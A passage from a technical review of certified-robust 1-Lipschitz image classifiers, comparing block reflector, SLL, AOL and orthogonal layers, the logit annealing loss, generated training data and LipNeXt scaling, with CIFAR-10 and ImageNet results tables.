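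A single layer of this kind cannot produce every orthogonal matrix, because its eigenvalues are all 1 or −1. It also requires a matrix inverse, or one per spatial frequency for a convolution. But W can have few columns, which keeps the inverses small.

BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from these layers, classified 81.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and certified 70.6% at radius 36/255. The largest SLL network, after its correction, classified 73.3% correctly and certified 64.8% at the same radius. At radius 108/255, however, BRONet certified only 42.5%, compared with 47.1% for SLL and 49.0% for AOL. Much of this difference may come from the margins used in each training loss.

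To isolate the effect of the layer, Lai and colleagues replaced only the convolutional layers in LiResNet, an earlier certified network. They trained all versions with the same new loss and four million additional images from a diffusion model. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for five of the seven layer types, as percentages of test images.

| Convolutional layer | Number of layers | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
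|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block reflector | 12 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| Ordinary convolution with a norm penalty | 12 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 54.2 |
| Orthogonal, Cayley transform | 6 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
| SLL | 12 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 53.3 |
| Orthogonal, Cholesky factorization | 6 | 85.4 | 76.6 | 65.7 | 53.3 |

Replacing SLL with block reflectors raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 1.5 points, but that gain is too small to attribute to T with confidence. The swap may also have changed the activation, because SLL has a ReLU built in. And two orthogonal layers with T = I, the same depth and the same number of parameters differed by 1.1 points, where one computed its orthogonal matrices with the Cayley transform and the other with a Cholesky factorization. The ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their norms came within 0.2 points of the block reflectors, which supports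 Kuang and colleagues' view that training can make the product bound competitive.

The rest of the training setup had a much larger effect than the choice of layer. In this experiment, an SLL network with 83 million parameters had a certified accuracy at radius 36/255 that was 12 percentage points higher than that of the original SLL network, which had 236 million. The gain comes from the new architecture, loss and data together.

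### Separating the layer from the loss and the data

The new loss, which Lai and colleagues call logit annealing, gives less weight to images that already have a large margin. They argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has limited capacity, which is better used on other images than on enlarging these margins. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, they added their changes to LiResNet one at a time.

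| Change, added to those above it | Certified at 36/255 | Gain | Certified at 108/255 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 35.3 | – | 16.9 | – |
| Logit annealing loss | 36.6 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| Length-preserving pooling | 37.1 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 0.1 |
| Block reflector layers | 37.6 | 0.5 | 19.6 | 0.8 |

The loss accounts for more than half of the improvement at both radii. The gains might have been different if Lai and colleagues had added the components in another order, but nothing in the table suggests that the layer is the main cause. In a smaller network made of block reflector layers, replacing ordinary cross-entropy with the new loss raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6%.

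Additional data had an even larger effect. With the four million generated images, BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.6% to 78.3% at 36/255 and from 42.5% to 54.5% at 108/255. Lai and colleagues also changed the batch size and removed weight decay here, but this is unlikely to explain gains of 8 to 12 points.

Attacks on the trained networks indicate how much a tighter certificate could add without retraining. A smaller BRONet had a certified accuracy of 69.9% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 and an accuracy of 76.1% under AutoAttack, so a perfect certificate could raise certified accuracy by at most 6.2 points. At 108/255 the figures are 40.4% and 62.6%, which allows a gain of up to 22.2 points. The true gain may be smaller, since AutoAttack can miss successful perturbations. Some of the gap also comes from multiplying the constants of separate layers and from using one bound for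 all inputs, which a better T within each layer would not change.

Results for Sandwich networks give a little more support to the idea that less conservative certificates improve certified accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a Sandwich network with 39 million parameters reached 24.7% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255, compared with 23.2% for an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters. The SLL figure predates the correction and may be too high. The two networks also came from different research groups that used different training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the certificate's effect. Sandwich networks also had the best certified accuracy in Juston and colleagues' tests on 121 small datasets.

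### LipNeXt and the effect of scale

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained certified networks with up to two billion parameters. All the trainable matrices inside the blocks are orthogonal, so T = I. The optimizer keeps each matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix at each step, rather than computing the matrix from unconstrained parameters. Because the steps are small, a few terms of the exponential's power series are usually enough. A singular value decomposition once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

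The network has no convolutions. Instead, it shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction, which moves information between positions without changing the norm of the activations. The activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. When applied to half the channels, it is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation before and after.

Without additional data, a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters reached 85.0% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt network reached 57.0% ordinary and 41.2% certified accuracy, compared with 49.3% and 37.6% for BRONet, which has 86 million parameters. Adding two million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy to 40.7%, 0.5 percentage points below LipNeXt's.

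Networks of similar size can differ in certified accuracy even when T is the same. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, with 64 million parameters, reached 71.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and 45.9% at 108/255. BRONet, with 68 million parameters and mostly orthogonal layers, reached 70.6% and 42.5%. The 3.4-point gap at the larger radius is more than twice the gap between SLL and block reflectors in LiResNet. It must come mainly from other parts of the design, such as the architecture, the loss and the optimizer.

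Hu and colleagues tested several of these parts. Removing either of two measures that stabilize the optimizer lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 by less than one point, as did replacing the activation with MaxMin. Removing the shifts lowered it by almost 20 points, because the network could no longer combine information from neighbouring pixels. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of a 32-block network raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. They did not replace the orthogonal matrices with AOL, CPL or SLL layers in any of these tests.

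The choice of layer still affects how far a network can be scaled, because some layers require more computation than others. On eight graphics processors, one training epoch on ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt network with one billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which is less than a tenth of the size. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision, while LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers. Rounding at low precision can raise a matrix's norm above 1, which could invalidate the certificate. If each of the 64 matrices in a network with 32 blocks had norm 1.001, the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant would be about 1.07. Hu and colleagues report no measured norms for the final matrices.

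Hu and colleagues also state that AOL, CPL and SLL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. If the columns of W are orthonormal, all three formulas give T = I. This would explain why replacing one good layer with another changes certified accuracy so little. They refer to experimental evidence but present no measurements, and Prach and Lampert's measurements cover only a few AOL layers that started with orthogonal columns. A direct test would train the same residual network with several formulas for T, starting from weights whose columns overlap, and measure both the certified accuracy and the remaining overlap.
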